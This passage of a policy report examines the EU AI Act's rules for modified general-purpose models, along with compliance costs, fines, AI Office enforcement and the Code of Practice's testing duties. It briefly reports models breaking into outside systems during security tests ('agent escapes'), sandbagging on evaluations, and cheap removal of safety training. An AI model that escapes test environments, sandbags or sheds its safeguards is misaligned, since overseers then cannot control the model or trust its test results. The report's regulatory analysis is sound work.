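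Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that Cursor first continued the model's general training on a large dataset consisting mostly of code, then used large-scale reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks. Moonshot confirmed both stages in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces. According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026), a Cursor vice-president said that about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from Moonshot's base model. Cursor therefore used about three times as much compute as Moonshot had, or nine times the one-third threshold. For Composer 2.5, released in May on the same base, the newsletter *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) puts Cursor's share at 85%, which is about 17 times the threshold.

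Cursor's figures may include compute that the Commission would exclude, such as compute used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning. But the modification would fall below the one-third threshold only if less than a ninth of Cursor's compute for Composer 2 counted, which seems unlikely. Dataconomy reports that the vice-president also said the model's benchmark performance was "very different" from Kimi's, which supports the view that the change was significant.

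Composer 2 may even exceed the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the original model, Kimi K2.5, accounts for a quarter of the total compute, the total passes the threshold once Kimi K2.5's share exceeds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Kimi K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 32 billion of its roughly one trillion parameters for each token. Using those active parameters in the Commission's formula, 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP corresponds to about 13 trillion training tokens. Several much smaller models in the guidelines' annex were trained on more tokens than that, so Kimi K2.5 could well have been too.

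This matters legally only if Composer 2 is a general-purpose model. Cursor describes it as specialised entirely in coding. The Commission's April 2025 draft guidelines listed models that can only write code as an example of narrow models, but the final guidelines drop this example and count code as a kind of text. Hacker and Holweg argue that coding is broad, because the same model can write software for banks, hospitals and weapons. Composer 2 also answers questions, writes plans and searches the web, so Cursor would struggle to argue that the model performs only a narrow set of tasks. Neither Cursor nor the Commission appears to have said publicly how the Act applies to the model.

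Composer 2 suggests that the one-third rule will matter most for well-funded companies that build on open-weight models. These companies avoid the cost of the initial training but may still have the duties of a provider.

### Compute as a measure of change

Compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model's risks. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) reviews research showing that developers can undo a model's safety training at fairly low cost while keeping most of its abilities. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards by accident, as it did in one cited study that used common, harmless datasets.

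Cheap modifications can also make models more capable. Williams and colleagues cite an analysis of techniques such as teaching a model to use tools, or having it generate several answers and choose the best. Most of the techniques improved benchmark results more than using five times as much training compute would have, and the fine-tuning involved typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Some modifications, such as new instructions or a connection to a document database, need no training.

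Modifications that use a lot of compute may change the risks very little. A company could train a model on trillions of tokens of well-curated industrial data, or of text in a few more languages, without making it more dangerous. The one-third rule would still make the company a provider and, if the original was a systemic-risk model, impose the full upper-tier duties. The company could argue that the change was not significant, but it would need evidence.

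The Commission accepted these errors to get a rule that a startup can check with simple arithmetic. This is reasonable because so many people modify models. Williams and colleagues report that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. If each modifier had to assess its model's risks before learning whether it was a provider, most of that work would fall on people whose changes were harmless.

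### Measuring behaviour directly

The obvious alternative is to test how differently the modified model behaves. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes two ways to do this. It was written for the Joint Research Centre, whose expert studies informed the guidelines, but it does not represent the Commission's position.

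One way is to measure the abilities of both models in four cognitive domains and add up the differences:

distance = |C_o1 − C_m1| + |C_o2 − C_m2| + |C_o3 − C_m3| + |C_o4 − C_m4|

C_o is the original model's level in each domain, and C_m is the modified model's. If fine-tuning raises one level by 2 points and leaves the other three unchanged, the distance is 2. It is also 2 if all four levels rise by half a point. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this sum to the largest single difference because successive changes in the same direction add up, so a developer could not hide a large change by splitting it into small steps.

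The other way is to give both models the same multiple-choice questions and compare their answers, correcting for agreement by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 1 means the models always choose the same answer with full confidence, and 0 means they agree no more than two unrelated models of the same accuracy would. This method detects narrow changes that the ability profile may miss, but the result depends heavily on which questions are chosen.

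Pacchiardi and colleagues favour ability profiles because general-purpose models are defined by their breadth. These profiles have a serious drawback for safety, because a model that has lost its safeguards may have the same knowledge as before and only be more likely to help with dangerous requests. The distance between its profiles before and after the change would then be close to zero. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's tendencies can change while its abilities stay the same, and suggest adding tendencies to the profile in future work.

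They leave the cut-off for a "new" model to policymakers. They also discuss cheaper proxies, such as compute or the amount of fine-tuning data, but researchers would first have to check these against measured changes in behaviour. Until they do, there is little evidence that a third is a better cut-off than a tenth or a half. A behavioural test would also move the cost to the modifier, which would have to run the full set of tests on both models to find out whether it was regulated.

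### Hacker and Holweg's hybrid test

Hacker and Holweg want to keep the one-third compute threshold and add a check, which they call "consequence scanning", for risky modifications that use little compute. The modifier would list what could go wrong because of its change and who could be harmed, using an engineering method that ranks failures by severity, likelihood and ease of detection. If the scan revealed a major new risk, the modifier would become a provider however little compute it used.

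Their criticism of the April 2025 draft still applies because the Commission kept the one-third indicator. The table compares how the two tests would usually treat common modifications.

| Modification | Commission's compute indicator | Hacker and Holweg's test |
|---|---|---|
| New standing instructions for the model | Not met | Not a provider, unless the instructions create a major risk |
| Connection to an ordinary company archive | Not met | Not a provider |
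| Light fine-tuning on harmless data | Not met | Not a provider |
| Light fine-tuning on biased or hateful data | Not met | Provider |
| Disabling safeguards by changing parameters | Usually not met | Provider |
| Reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback | Depends on the compute | Usually a provider |
| Fine-tuning with over a third of the original compute | Met | Provider, unless there is extensive evidence against it |

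This test catches the dangerous cases better, but it would bring many more small firms under regulation. Startups commonly use reinforcement learning from feedback to make a model more helpful or polite, and Hacker and Holweg would treat these startups as providers unless testing showed that the risks had not changed. "Major risk" is also a matter of judgement, so the radiology startup, whose model could miss a tumour, might not know whether its risk scan was right until a regulator disagreed.

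Hacker and Holweg propose intermediate duties. Before release, firms making substantial changes would do a risk assessment proportionate to the change, while those making minor changes would do only the internal scan and keep records. This would remove the sudden jump in duties at the one-third threshold, but it would also create paperwork for thousands of fine-tuners who currently have none under the model rules.

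Hacker and Holweg also want the original provider and the modifier to share the testing. The provider would test the original on standard benchmarks, and the modifier would repeat those tests on its own version, compare the results and add tests for its intended use. In the radiology case, the startup would have to investigate only the differences and the medical use, not every risk of the underlying model. Because the scheme depends on access to the unmodified original, they propose a voluntary repository where providers would deposit reference copies. They also propose a new legal presumption of fault against providers that did not deposit a copy and could not otherwise show that the original was sound.

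Hacker and Holweg accept that the whole scheme could be prohibitive for small firms. Those that mainly customise existing models could limit themselves to consequence scanning, following established codes of conduct and filling in documentation templates. A ten-person startup could probably afford this if someone else writes the templates, but it would not reduce the startup's liability if its model harmed someone.

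### Liability below the line

A modifier that stays below the one-third threshold avoids the Act's duties for model providers, but it may still owe compensation under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive. The directive, which member states must bring into national law by December 2026, explicitly applies to software and AI. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market counts as its manufacturer, but is not liable for defects unrelated to the change. The directive provides compensation for death, injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data.

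Hacker and Holweg argue that "substantial modification" should mean the same under the directive as under the AI Act, so that every new provider is also a new manufacturer. The courts have not yet decided this. Very few modifiers would count as manufacturers if the courts adopted the one-third threshold, and many more would if they adopted the hybrid test.

National tort law, which governs compensation for wrongful harm, applies in either case and also covers harms outside the directive, such as defamation. Hacker and Holweg cite a 2013 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice that Google could be liable for defamatory search suggestions if it failed to act once it knew about them. They expect courts to apply similar reasoning to companies that fine-tune language models.

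One proposal for dividing responsibility is to run the same test on the original and modified models. If only the modified model produces the harmful output, the modifier would be liable. If the original does too, its provider would be liable, and if the modification made an existing problem worse, both may be. To use this test in its defense, a startup needs a copy of the original model or continued access to it, along with records of its own training data and tests. These are worth keeping even though the Act does not require them from a firm below the threshold.

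*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that the Act's use-based rules can also apply after an AI system is changed, such as when someone repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use. A startup that adapts a general chatbot to screen job applicants would have to meet those rules no matter how little compute it used.

### Who pays under each approach

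Williams and colleagues compare three ways to deal with risky modifications. They can be combined, but each puts the cost in a different place.

Regulating modifiers directly makes them pay for registration, documentation, testing or safeguards, depending on the rules. It lets the authorities act against the person who made the dangerous change. But compliance is a heavier burden for small firms, some of which would leave the market or never enter it. A modifier may also lack the information to comply well, especially if it has only API access to the model. The public pays for the additional staff the regulator needs to supervise far more companies.

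A legislature could instead require original developers to limit what others do with their models. These developers might have to test likely modifications in advance, monitor fine-tuning, vet customers or block large changes. One example in the paper is a cap on fine-tuning at 10% of the original compute, with extra checks for anything larger. Placing these duties on the original developer avoids duplicated work, because one developer's safeguard can protect thousands of products. Hacker and Holweg similarly argue on economic grounds that duties should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply.

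The developer bears the burden first, but modifiers may then face higher prices, surveillance of their data or lost access. A developer that is liable for other people's modifications and earns little from them has a reason to prohibit more than is necessary. The 10% cap would not affect the radiology startup, but a developer might ban all fine-tuning on medical data to be safe. For open-weight models, most of these controls are impractical because anyone can modify a downloaded copy.

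The remaining approach relies on tort law and voluntary guidance. It has the lowest upfront cost, and firms pay compensation only after harm occurs. But victims bear the loss if they cannot prove who caused it, and proving this is difficult when two companies have trained the model and neither has to disclose how. Developers and modifiers can also shift liability between themselves by contract. A startup that depends on a large developer's model may have little choice but to accept a clause making it responsible for both companies' mistakes.

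Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now and making original developers account for likely modifications. They would regulate modifiers only if serious risks remained, and only those modifying models already covered by the rules. These modifiers would have to register if they knowingly and significantly weakened safeguards, or had other reason to believe that their changes could create unacceptable risks. They would also have to show either that the risk was still acceptable or that they had taken adequate precautions.

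Compute would be only one warning sign in this scheme. The suggested starting point is a fixed amount, such as 10% of the threshold for regulating the original developers, which would be 10^24 FLOP if applied to the EU's systemic-risk tier. California's vetoed SB 1047 also used a fixed amount for fine-tuning. A modifier can check a fixed amount without knowing how much compute was used to train the original model.

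Of the proposals, this one comes closest to matching modifiers' duties to the risk they add. The radiology startup would have no duties as long as it left the safeguards alone and had no reason to expect serious new dangers, while someone who deliberately disabled them would have duties even if the fine-tuning cost only a few hundred dollars. Startups that weaken safeguards by accident would be harder to handle because they would have no duties until they noticed, so original developers would need to provide cheap tests that reveal the problem before release.

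## Compliance costs and the size of the provider

Every provider in the upper tier has the same list of duties, regardless of size. A company that spends hundreds of millions of euros on a model would probably spend less than 1% of that amount on compliance. For a startup that rents its hardware, similar work could cost 5% to 15% of its spending on the model, and more if it has to build a security team from nothing. These figures are rough. The most detailed public estimate for general-purpose models dates from December 2023, before negotiators had settled the law, and nobody appears to have published a newer one that covers what the Code of Practice would cost a small provider.

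### The parts of the bill

CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the steps a provider follows under the Code's Safety and Security chapter. The provider first writes a company-wide framework that explains how it will assess risks and defines how much risk it will accept. Before each major release, it identifies the model's risks, which must include four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. It then works out how each risk could cause harm, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. If a risk exceeds the accepted level, the provider adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It justifies the result in a report on the model and keeps monitoring the model after release.

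Some of this work recurs with every model and some does not. The table sorts the duties by what makes their cost grow.

| Part of the bill | Once per company | Again for each model | Grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk framework | Writing it, setting risk levels, assigning responsibility | Little | Changes in the company's methods |
| Risk assessment and model report | Hiring a test team | Tests, risk scenarios, the report | The model's capabilities and the number of major updates |
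| Documentation and training-data summary | Record-keeping | Writing both | Further training |
| Security of the weights | Access controls, protected hardware, specialist staff | Little, if the systems are the same | Sites that hold a copy and people with access |
| Monitoring and incident reporting | Logs, procedures, an on-call rota | Adapting them | Users and incidents |
| Legal staff | A lawyer or an outside firm | Reviewing the documents | Questions from the AI Office |

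Even the smallest duties in the table can recur. A provider that trains a model further after release must update the public summary of the training content every six months, or sooner if there is a material change, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*.

Incident reporting involves little paperwork but requires people to be available. According to DeepLearning.AI's *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, the Code gives providers two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a cybersecurity breach and ten days for a death, counted from when they learn of the incident. A large company already has staff on duty at weekends, but a ten-person startup may have to put its engineers on call, even if no incident ever happens.

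### The Future Society's estimate

The 2023 estimate comes from *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis*, which The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, published just before the last round of negotiations on the Act. It estimates the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models, known as Article 28b, because they were the strictest under consideration. The figures are therefore out of date, but the method is still useful.

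The analysts combined public data with interviews at AI companies and evaluation organisations. For internal testing, they assumed that a provider would need five extra full-time staff for three months: three operations or legal officers on €200,000 a year and two researchers on about €425,000. These are San Francisco salaries, which they put at two to three times European ones. They assumed the work would take a third longer for every tenfold increase in training compute. They added a sum for outside evaluators and a flat €360,000 for technical documentation and a quality management system, the internal procedures a company uses to check its own compliance.

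| Training compute (FLOP) | Internal testing | Outside evaluation | Documentation and quality management | Total | Investment in the model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €363,000 | €101,000 | €360,000 | €824,000 | €60.7 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €981,000 | €234 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.41 million | €1.99 billion | 0.07% |

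From the smallest model to the largest, the compliance cost rises by a factor of 1.7 while the investment rises by a factor of 33. At that rate, doubling the investment adds only about 11% to the compliance cost. The Future Society called the costs negligible in arguing for stricter binding rules for models of 10^24 FLOP and above. Its conclusion fits the companies it had in mind. It counted six private developers with models between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

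The analysts also charged the full €360,000 to every model, although about €330,000 of it pays for the quality management system, which a company sets up once. If C is the cost per company, M the cost per model and n the number of models, then

average cost per model = C/n + M

At 10^25 FLOP, the compliance cost per company (C) is €330,000 and the cost per model (M) is about €651,000. A startup with one model therefore pays about €981,000. A company with five models pays about €717,000 per model, or 27% less, which gives large developers an advantage even before accounting for how much they invest.

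### What the percentage depends on

The Future Society's percentages follow from a simple formula. If F is the compliance bill and I is the investment in the model,

share = F / (F + I)

If compliance costs €824,000 (F) and the firm invests €60.7 million (I), compliance makes up 1.34% of the two combined. For a firm that invests €5 million, the same compliance cost makes up 14%. When F is small compared with I, halving the investment nearly doubles the share, so the share depends as much on how one measures investment as on the cost of compliance.

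The Future Society used generous assumptions to estimate the investment in each model. It assumed that developers buy their chips, because cloud companies often lacked large enough clusters for the biggest training runs. It also assumed a year's payroll of €41.4 million for every model, half of what OpenAI had spent on staff in 2022. At 10^24 FLOP, that payroll makes up more than two-thirds of the investment, but few startups have a payroll close to that size.

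At the illustrative price of $4 per chip-hour used earlier, 10^24 FLOP costs about $1.1 million, so a startup today with a budget of €5 million could rent the chips to train a model of that scale and still pay its staff. The model would normally fall below the systemic-risk threshold, and the startup would avoid most of the duties whose costs The Future Society estimated.

Renting the computing power for a training run at the threshold of 10^25 FLOP costs about $11 million, or roughly €10 million. If the startup spends another €10 million on staff, the €981,000 compliance bill is 4.7% of the total, about eleven times The Future Society's figure for a model of that size. The European Commission estimated in 2024 that such a training run cost tens of millions of euros. With an investment of €50 million, compliance would make up 1.9% of the total.

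Compliance can take an even larger share of spending for firms that modify existing models. Under the fallback rule described earlier, a firm that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model of unknown size becomes its provider after using about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or about $3.7 million of rented computation. It then has all the upper-tier duties for a model that someone else spent far more to train. If it invests €5 million in the modification, a compliance bill of €981,000 would be 16% of its combined spending.

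Whether a firm can afford compliance depends on how much money it has available, which these percentages don't measure. A startup with €100 million in the bank can pay €981,000 however little it spent on training. But a startup that has spent nearly all its money on the model may be unable to pay even a small percentage of that spending, because many of the compliance costs come before the model earns anything.

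### What the estimate leaves out

The Future Society's cost estimate does not include protecting the model's weights, although Article 28b required adequate cybersecurity. It also leaves out the continuing costs of monitoring and incident reporting. The analysts counted only work they considered new, and assumed that the companies already had red teams to test their models. A startup without a red team would have to pay for one.

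The Code is also more detailed than the draft they priced. CSET judged its safety chapter significantly more rigorous than industry best practice in July 2025, so even large developers had new work to do. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, found the heaviest requirements mostly feasible for big companies, which leaves open whether small ones could meet them. The Code gives no cost estimate. As *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act* points out, it says only that assessing and mitigating systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources".

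Security is probably the most important omitted cost for a small firm. Thieves want a model's weights for what the model can do, regardless of the size of the company that trained it, so a small provider with a strong model may face the same attackers as a large one. Large developers can spread the cost of a security team over many models and already need one to protect their trade secrets. A startup may have to hire its first security specialist, although a cloud company can do much of the work of guarding the hardware if the startup rents it. A provider that publishes its weights has little reason to protect them from theft after release.

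There seems to be no public figure for what this costs a small provider. Suppose a European startup hires two security engineers, one person for monitoring and incidents, and a lawyer. At €100,000 each, half of what The Future Society assumed for an operations officer in San Francisco, they would cost €400,000 a year. In a little over two years, that would equal the estimated bill for a 10^24 FLOP model. The startup would want some of this security even without the law, so only part of the sum is a cost of designation.

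Other errors make The Future Society's estimate too high. European salaries are lower, and the final Act does not require model providers to have a quality management system as such, although the Code's risk framework serves a similar purpose. The true total could be well above or below the estimate. If the compliance cost at 10^25 FLOP were five times as high, it would be about €4.9 million. That is 2% of the cost for a developer that invests €234 million, and 20% for one that invests €20 million. An error of that size would not change the conclusion that large developers can afford the rules, but it would undermine the same conclusion about startups.

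### Where the 17% figure comes from

Critics of the Act's burden often quote much higher percentages, the best known being 17%. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, write that compliance with the Act could account for up to 17% of an AI system's total cost, citing a 2021 publication by Laurer and colleagues.

Given its date, the calculation can only refer to high-risk systems, because the Commission's 2021 proposal regulated only uses of AI. The figure is also an upper limit, though people can easily leave out "up to" when they repeat it.

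The 17% figure gives absurd results when applied to models. For a recruitment tool that costs €200,000, it comes to €34,000, but for The Future Society's 10^25 FLOP model it would come to about €40 million, some forty times the estimated compliance cost.

Another common figure, €193,000 to €330,000 for a quality management system, also comes from the debate over high-risk systems. The Future Society took the upper end from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment, along with €20,000 to €30,000 for technical documentation. It argued that general-purpose models are more complex but that Article 28b required less, and it assumed that these two differences cancel out. As a result, 44% of its estimated compliance cost for the smallest model comes from a figure meant for high-risk systems.

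Later estimates for high-risk systems are also in the hundreds of thousands. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports that Germany's Federal Statistical Office put the cost in 2024 at roughly $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year, while Marino and Lane cite an estimate of up to €400,000 for some systems. These estimates are relevant to the hospital supplier in the earlier example, whose product may count as high-risk, but they do not cover the costs of the company that trained the underlying model.

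### Relief for small firms

The Act's relief for small firms mostly helps those that build AI systems. Article 62 requires member states to give small and medium-sized enterprises priority access to regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test products under a regulator's supervision. It also provides for training, advice and lower conformity assessment fees. A model provider can use the advice but doesn't benefit from the lower fees, because the model rules don't require a conformity assessment.

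The main concession for model providers is that small firms may comply in simplified ways. This reduces the costs that depend on the organisation more than those that depend on the model, so it lowers C more than M in the formula above. A ten-person company can assign responsibility for risk in a paragraph, while a company with thousands of staff may need a committee and an internal audit. But a small firm still has to test whether its model can help someone build a weapon or break into a network, and those tests are no cheaper for a small company.

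In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended several benefits for small businesses to "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees and up to €150 million in turnover. In the preamble, lawmakers argue that companies which outgrow the small-business category still struggle with administrative work. The benefits listed by ACT (2026), a trade association for small technology firms, include simplified technical documentation, a quality management system scaled to the company's size and priority access to sandboxes.

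The duties of model providers did not change. ACT had asked for similar relief from these duties and complains that its members who build on or with these models "don't get the same breathing room". It also points out that the delays for high-risk systems do not reduce what a firm eventually pays to comply.

Staff and turnover are also poor measures of whether an AI developer is "small". Under the EU's standard definition, a medium-sized enterprise has fewer than 250 employees and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million. A new laboratory with 200 researchers, no product and €1 billion from investors can qualify, provided that no large company controls it. Relief based on this definition would go to some of the developers who need it least. Spending on the model would be a better measure of whether a provider can afford the work, as New York's legislature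 recognised in its original bill.

### Fines

The EU AI Act has separate fines for AI systems and general-purpose models, as the law firm Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11* explains. Only the fines for AI systems have a lower cap for small firms. For most breaches by the provider of a high-risk system, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Sorena's compliance guide, *EU AI Act Enforcement*, says the higher of the two amounts applies to large firms and the lower to small firms.

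Article 101, which covers model providers, contains no such exception. On the European Commission's *Article 101* page, which takes account of the Omnibus, the cap is still the higher amount for everyone. With T as annual turnover,

cap for a small provider of a high-risk system = the lower of 3% × T and €15 million

cap for any model provider = the higher of 3% × T and €15 million

With a turnover of €5 million, the radiology startup would risk a fine of at most €150,000, or 3% of its turnover, if its tool broke the rules for high-risk systems. If the startup modified a model so heavily that it became the model's provider, the cap for any breach of the model rules would be €15 million.

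The Commission is unlikely to fine a tiny firm €15 million for a late document. But investors and insurers also have to consider the maximum, and there is no record of actual fines yet to guide them. Extending the lower cap to small model providers would reduce this uncertainty without removing any safety duty. However, a laboratory with billions in funding and almost no revenue would then face a trivial maximum fine, so there is reason to link the cap to spending or funding as well as turnover.

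A provider can also be fined for how it handles the regulator's requests for information. The grounds in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* include ignoring a request and supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, whether deliberately or through negligence. The same €15 million cap applies. A startup that answers in a hurry without a lawyer therefore risks a fine even if its model is harmless.

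### The first requests for information

The AI Office began using these powers within a month of receiving them. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq gives 29 August, but that must be too late, because Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

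The recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia. The more than 30 companies without a public summary of their training content had also not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office, according to Mondaq. They had to supply the summary and explain how they complied with EU copyright rules.

The missing summaries are weak evidence about cost. The summary is one of the cheaper duties because the Commission supplies a template, yet dozens of companies still had not published one a year after the duty began. Some may have lacked the staff. Others may not have known that they were providers, or may not have wanted to tell copyright holders what they had used. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) notes that the Commission did not name the companies, so it is unclear how many were small.

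Keeping in touch with the AI Office seems to have spared some companies a formal request. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the Commission had not written to every provider because it had already held close talks with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). Large developers have policy staff in Brussels for such talks. A startup may have nobody assigned to them, and may then have to write its documentation, copyright policy and answers all at once to meet the AI Office's deadline, so emailing the Office early would be an easy precaution.

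Customers can also trigger an inquiry. A firm that builds on a model has a legal right to complain to the AI Office about the model's provider, and Mondaq expects well-supported complaints to lead to further requests. The Office has opened a reporting channel for these complaints.

Safety enforcement has so far concentrated on the two best-known developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. Both disclosed in July that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. On 11 September a spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The Commission later sent each company two requests about the incidents and received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). It had imposed no penalty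 by early December.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites people familiar with the matter as saying that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

The case could affect smaller providers' costs, depending on how the law is interpreted. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, but according to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission may treat the break-ins as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If that view prevails, an upper-tier provider will have to secure its test environments as well as its weights. Even Anthropic had trouble with this. KultureGeek attributes its incidents to a configuration error at an outside testing partner, which gave the model real internet access in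 what should have been a simulation. A startup that relies on outside testers would have to check their set-up too, or pay someone to do it.

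## Testing and outside verification

The Code of Practice, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in full, requires providers to test their models themselves for each systemic risk. It also requires testing by independent outsiders, with two exceptions that matter a great deal to newcomers.

### What a provider must show

The provider's evaluations must be "at least state-of-the-art". The provider can combine methods such as question sets, practical tasks, simulations and adversarial testing (red-teaming). It can also run a human uplift study, which measures how much better people do a task with the model than without it. Some of the testing must be open-ended, in case the model does something nobody predicted.

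The testers must also draw out the model's best performance, a process called *elicitation*. They have to be at least as good at this as the people who might misuse the model. If a criminal group could fine-tune the model or connect it to hacking tools, the testers have to try that too. They need suitable access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards, and must guard against "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

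The Code suggests that test staff have a doctorate or equivalent experience, have developed a published test method, or have worked in the field for three years. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. A large company with four teams could therefore test for the four mandatory risks in a month, while a startup with one team testing for them in turn would need nearly four months.

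Outside evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models, secure systems of their own and financial independence from the provider. After release, the provider must also give outside evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The provider's report to the AI Office includes the results, the elicitation methods, any available outside reports and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

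### A biology trial from design to report

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work that could be misused. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR (2026), an evaluation organisation whose researcher Luca Righetti helped lead it.

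The team designed five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to use a pipette accurately, grow human cells, assemble DNA, produce a common laboratory virus and measure RNA. An ethics board approved the plan, and the team registered it publicly before participants started. The team then recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience.

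An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. Participants worked alone in a secure laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 and attended for about 22,600 hours in total. Two coordinators collected and shuffled the samples so that the assessors didn't know which group each came from.

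If all 77 users had matched the heaviest, who used 1.4 million tokens, the total would have been 108 million. Computing would then have cost about $8,000 at $75 per million tokens, a high price at the time. Nearly all the money therefore went on staff, participants and the laboratory.

Four people with access to the models completed the three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group. The report came out in February 2026, six months after the last session. According to METR, four new frontier models appeared during the trial, and companies typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and its planned release. Smaller studies can also take months to plan and run, according to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

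Even this trial could not rule out that the models helped. The team had expected about 19% of the internet group to finish the core tasks, but fewer than 7% did. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. A standard calculation suggests that a 90% chance would require about 440 people in each group, nearly six times as many as the trial had. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimate that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This range probably rules out a very large effect, but not a moderate one.

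### Why absence costs more to prove than presence

One success is enough to show that a model has an ability. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that Anthropic's model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. It concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access.

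The model failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, but AISI did not treat this as proof of inability because the model had got stuck on an ordinary IT section. The Decoder later reported that a newer version of Mythos completed the simulation in three of ten attempts.

Simple probability explains much of the difference in cost. Suppose a model has the same chance of success, p, in each independent attempt. After n failures and no successes, the highest value of p that testers cannot rule out with 95% confidence is

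p_max = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails a task ten times in a row, its success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes 299 consecutive failures. An attempt at one of AISI's cyber tasks costs about $10 on average, according to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, so 299 attempts cost about $3,000 for one task and $212,000 for a suite of 71. If the model succeeds 30% of the time, testers need three or four attempts on average to see it succeed, which cost less than $40.

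Failed attempts tend to cost more than successful ones, because a run ends once it succeeds but otherwise often continues until the budget runs out. In *AutoformBench* (2026), a test of computer-checkable mathematics, the average failed run cost about $57 and the average successful one $28. Some of this gap may arise because harder tasks take longer.

The formula also covers only one test set-up. The models solved about 8% of AISI's cyber tasks only after AISI raised the token budget from 10 million to 50 million per attempt. Success rates rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the budget. In AISI's example, a model might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 5 percentage points per doubling, so the next 5 points would require 100 million tokens per attempt. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen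 and colleagues, 2026) found that low fixed budgets can increasingly understate newer models' abilities, although the benefit of more tokens varied widely between benchmarks.

For a small provider whose model is probably harmless, the cost of showing this depends on how capable the model is. A model that does much worse than experts on biology questions is unlikely to help a weapon-maker much, and the provider can establish that cheaply. But METR reports that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of virology experts in their own specialties in early 2025, and a startup's model may now do the same without being close to the frontier. Such a score can't rule out danger, although the trial suggests that these scores overstate how much a novice can achieve in a laboratory.

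Under the Code, a startup must show that its model's risk is acceptable with a safety margin, but not that the risk is zero. The margin must allow for the possibility that tests understated what the model can do. A startup that can't afford thorough tests may therefore have to add safeguards its model doesn't need, which could make the product worse.

### Prices and evaluators' time

Published prices for running tests vary widely. *EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tasks about the Earth and natural hazards, cost between $43 and $3,272 to run, depending on the model. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) collects prices for many others, including PaperBench, in which an AI agent tries to reproduce 20 research papers, and the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, which ran nine models on nine benchmarks. Most of these tests do not measure dangerous abilities,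 but they use methods similar to those of tests that do.

| Item | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
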